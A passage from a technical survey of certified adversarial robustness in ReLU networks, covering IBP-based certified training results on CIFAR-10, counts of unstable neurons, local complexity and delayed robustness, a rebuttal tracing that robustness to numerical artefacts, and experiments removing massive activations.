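The best α in the benchmark was 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, adding a small amount of the IBP loss is apparently enough to make an adversarially trained network verifiable.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. CC-Dist, the method of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, brings the features in the student's last hidden layer closer to the teacher's. AD-CERT, introduced by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the adversarial loss in the mixture with one that trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities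 that the teacher gives the original.

The teachers are evidence that a network can be robust without being provably robust. At 2/255, the CC-Dist teacher classified 73.26% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, and its student 70.71%. On the first 500 images, the verifier certified only 1.2% for the teacher but 64.4% for the student. At 8/255, the teacher was again more accurate under attack, with 41.62% against the student's 36.80%, but the verifier certified none of the teacher's images. AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, but it is unlikely to miss enough to explain so large a gap between the teachers' accuracy under attack and their certified accuracy.

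### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Certified accuracy is 100% minus the certified robust error. These are the results for the infinity norm, in percent:

| Training | Unperturbed, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unperturbed, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
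| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

(The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs. SortNet is not a ReLU network.)

Loosening the IBP loss has raised certified accuracy by about nine percentage points and accuracy on unperturbed images by more than eleven at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but it has barely raised certified accuracy at 8/255. Part of the progress reported earlier came from weak baselines. When Mao and colleagues tuned every method with the same care, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points at 2/255 and from 0.47 to 0.13 at 8/255.

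AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in the table, but it may not be the best method overall. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to comparing methods by single configurations, because every method can trade accuracy on unperturbed images for certified accuracy. They automatically searched for each method's best trade-offs and often found settings that beat its published results on both measures. SABR generally did better where accuracy on unperturbed images was high, and MTL-IBP where the guarantees were strong. They conclude that recent advances are smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

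SortNet's architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. A large enough score gap therefore certifies a prediction without any need to find the region boundaries, where neurons switch. At 8/255, where SortNet leads, limiting the slope everywhere has worked better than any method for ReLU networks in the table.

The region penalties of 2019 are far behind the networks in the table. At 2/255, MMR with adversarial training had a certified accuracy of 45.8% and classified 64.6% of unperturbed images correctly. The best PER network reached 52.1% and 73.3%. But these were small CNNs, while the networks in the table have seven layers and more than ten million parameters. Interval-based training on the small architecture also reached only 47.4%. Much of the improvement since then must therefore come from larger networks, better tuning and stronger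 verifiers, and the figures don't show how the older penalties would perform with the same advantages.

### Unstable neurons and fragmentation

Mao and colleagues also measured how many neurons are unstable, meaning that they switch between active and inactive near the data. They call the effect fragmentation, because each unstable neuron usually cuts the loss surface around an image into more pieces. Counting unstable neurons exactly is computationally hard, so they drew 50 random perturbations per image and counted the neurons they saw in both states. This gives a lower bound on the share of unstable neurons, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound.

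On MNIST, adversarial and certified training both reduced this share greatly compared with ordinary training. At radius 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. The EDAC network was at least as hard to attack, with 98.95% accuracy under attack compared with 98.27% for the IBP network. But the IBP network was much easier to verify. The verifier certified 98.26% of the test images for the IBP network, while for the EDAC network it failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

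The comparison between certified networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is more surprising:

| Training | Unstable neurons, lower and upper bound | Certified by interval arithmetic | Certified by branch-and-bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
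| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

(TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. STAPS does the same on a small box like SABR's.)

IBP has the fewest unstable neurons and the lowest certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the most unstable neurons and the highest certified accuracy. If larger regions made these networks robust, the order of certified accuracy should be roughly the reverse. The gap between the last two columns, which is the share of images that resist the attacks without a proof, is only 0.11% for IBP but 3.28% for MTL-IBP. This fits another explanation, in which more unstable neurons leave more images undecided, but a network allowed to keep them can fit the data better, and here the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss.

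All six networks in the table have few unstable neurons, so the table doesn't show what happens when there are many. Results for the EDAC network and the distillation teachers suggest that the verifier proves almost nothing in that case. A network apparently needs enough stable neurons for branch-and-bound to finish, but beyond that point, the harm from making more neurons stable can outweigh the benefit.

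Propagation tightness uses a local linear approximation of the network to compare the narrowest correct output intervals with those that IBP computes. A value near 1 means that IBP is almost exact, which requires strong restrictions on the weights. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower tightness, and the best networks had values near zero. At the larger radii, the relationship was unclear.

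### Regions that move away late in training

Ordinary training can also move region boundaries away from the data if it continues long enough. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after they had fitted the training set, and found that the networks began to resist PGD attacks. They call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

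They explain it with a measure called local complexity, which approximates the number of region boundaries near a point x:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other, and go a distance r from x both ways along each one. The resulting 2P points are the corners of a small polytope around x.
2. Count the neurons in the first layer whose input is positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary of each such neuron cuts through the polytope.
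3. Pass the corners through the layer, treat the polytope that they now span as the new neighbourhood, and repeat the count in the next layer.
4. Add up the counts.

The first layer's count is exact for this polytope, but deeper layers distort the neighbourhood, so their counts are approximate. The region distance depends only on the nearest boundary, while local complexity counts every boundary that crosses the polytope. Local complexity can miss a close boundary because the polytope extends in only P directions. For CNNs, Humayun and colleagues used 25-dimensional neighbourhoods in a 3,072-dimensional input space, with r = 0.005.

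Local complexity around the data typically fell at first, then rose, then fell again. During the second fall, exact pictures of two-dimensional slices through the input space showed the region boundaries concentrating around the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. They observed it in a four-layer fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, in CNNs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in ResNet-18 without batch normalization. The ResNet began to resist PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack almost equalled its accuracy on unperturbed images.

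This robustness may not be real, because gradient masking can make PGD attacks fail and the experiments included no certificates. If it were real, it would be strong evidence that large regions matter.

### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Two years later, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog reproduced the effect in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) and showed that most of it disappears under stronger attacks. They used an infinity-norm radius of 0.06. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps had practically no accuracy under the stronger attacks.

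They trace the apparent robustness to two numerical side effects of very long training. One comes from the optimizer, Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. When the gradients have been tiny for a long time, this division produces steps that are far too large. The loss becomes unstable and many neurons die, meaning they output zero for every training image.

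The other side effect is in the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a score gap of 17, the loss is log(1 + e^(−17)), but 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−17) to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero. When the gap passes about 100, the exponential also rounds to zero, and the gradient PGD uses becomes zero. Van den Beemt and colleagues repaired the attack by dividing all scores by a common factor so that the largest difference between them was at most 20. This gives PGD a usable gradient again without changing which class has the highest score.

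They then removed the causes from training, which makes their study more informative than one that only used a stronger attack. For the MNIST network with a squared-error loss, they raised Adam's constant to 10⁻⁴ or used AMSGrad, a variant that limits the step size in another way. For the cross-entropy loss, they switched to 64-bit arithmetic. In all cases the loss was stable and the delayed robustness to PGD did not appear. Local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off instead of falling with AMSGrad, and stayed stable with 64-bit arithmetic.

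Long training therefore does not always produce the late fall in local complexity. In the unmodified runs, the fall came with an unstable loss, and dead neurons accumulated afterwards. A dead neuron is off at every training point, so its boundary does not separate any of them. If many neurons die, the regions around the data grow, but the network loses capacity. In the squared-error run, it also lost accuracy.

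The rebuttal does not explain all of the robustness, because the MNIST networks that had gone through the instability remained somewhat robust under the stronger attacks. Large regions and real robustness may therefore have occurred together in these networks, although the instability could have caused both.

### Region density and total variation

In 2025, Patel and Montúfar proved a bound on a network's total variation over the data in terms of the local density of its linear regions. Total variation here is the average length of the network's gradient over the data.

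Such a bound must also depend on other quantities, such as the size of the weights. Multiplying a network's output weights by ten makes every gradient ten times as long without moving any region boundary. (It also multiplies every score gap by ten, so robustness stays the same.) An average over the data can also be low even if the function is very steep in a few places, and one such place is enough for an adversarial example. The bound gives a reason to expect few regions and low variation to occur together, but it does not certify robustness at any particular input.

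### Self-supervised networks

The training task also affects the size of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared ordinary classifiers with networks that learn without labels, mainly by learning to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They computed the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice near three images from different classes. The networks were small, with about 67,000 parameters for MNIST and 166,000 for Fashion-MNIST, excluding their output layers.

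| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

SimSiam and BYOL only pull the outputs for the same image together, while SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that pulling merges linear regions and pushing splits them. On the MNIST slice, SimCLR's regions were on average almost three times as large as the classifier's.

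These comparisons measure accuracy and include no attacks or certificates, so they provide no direct evidence about robustness. They show that region size can vary by a factor of three to ten between networks of the same architecture trained without a region penalty. Region size alone is also a poor measure of a network's quality. A self-supervised network can collapse and give nearly the same output for every image, which makes it useless as a classifier and means its regions hardly matter.

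### Removing massive activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a causal experiment. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, cause region migration.

The argument again uses the distance to a hyperplane, now inside the network. Let h be the input to a layer, and w and b the weights and bias of one of its neurons. The 2-norm distance from h to the hyperplane where the neuron switches is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖₂. If one entry h_k is much larger than all the others together, and the weight w_k is not too small, then w_k h_k dominates the numerator and the distance grows in proportion to |h_k|. In networks with residual connections, later layers receive the same large entry, so it can keep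 their neurons from switching too.

To apply this to the network's input, Fahradyan and colleagues account for how a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. If every weight matrix has norm at most α, a perturbation of length δ has length at most (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ when it reaches layer ℓ. Their theorem guarantees that no neuron changes state within the ball if the large entry is big enough to cover this growth in every layer. It applies to fully connected residual networks and requires the input itself to contain the large entry. The theorem concerns only changes in neuron state, so it does not bound the gradient or the distance to the decision boundary.

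In their experiments, massive activations, falling local complexity and resistance to AutoAttack appeared at about the same time in training. This held for fully connected networks, ResNet-18, image transformers and language models. But the attack radii were small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.0025, which is 1/24 of the 0.06 that van den Beemt and colleagues used, and less than one grey level if pixels range from 0 to 1. The two sets of results are compatible, since a network can gain some robustness at a tiny radius and have none at a realistic one.

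They then set the largest activations to zero in trained transformers, and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct:

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
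| Image transformer | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Image transformer | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

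Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and made predictions much easier to change, while removing random ones did little. This is good evidence that massive activations keep neurons from switching. The evidence that switching caused the loss of robustness is weaker, because removing the largest activations also sharply lowered accuracy. A damaged network may have smaller score gaps and steeper gradients, and either would make its predictions less stable regardless of how the regions changed. Transformers also have no true linear regions, so local complexity in them only counts sign changes near the data.

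None of the experiments described here changed region size while holding the gradients fixed, as moving the boundary does in the four-region network. Small regions by themselves never make a network vulnerable, because adding cancelling pairs of neurons to a ReLU network can make its regions arbitrarily small without changing its function. It is still an open question how much robustness a trained network gains when its boundaries move away from the data and its slopes stay the same. The gain depends on how steep the neighbouring regions are, which neither local complexity nor a count of unstable neurons measures.
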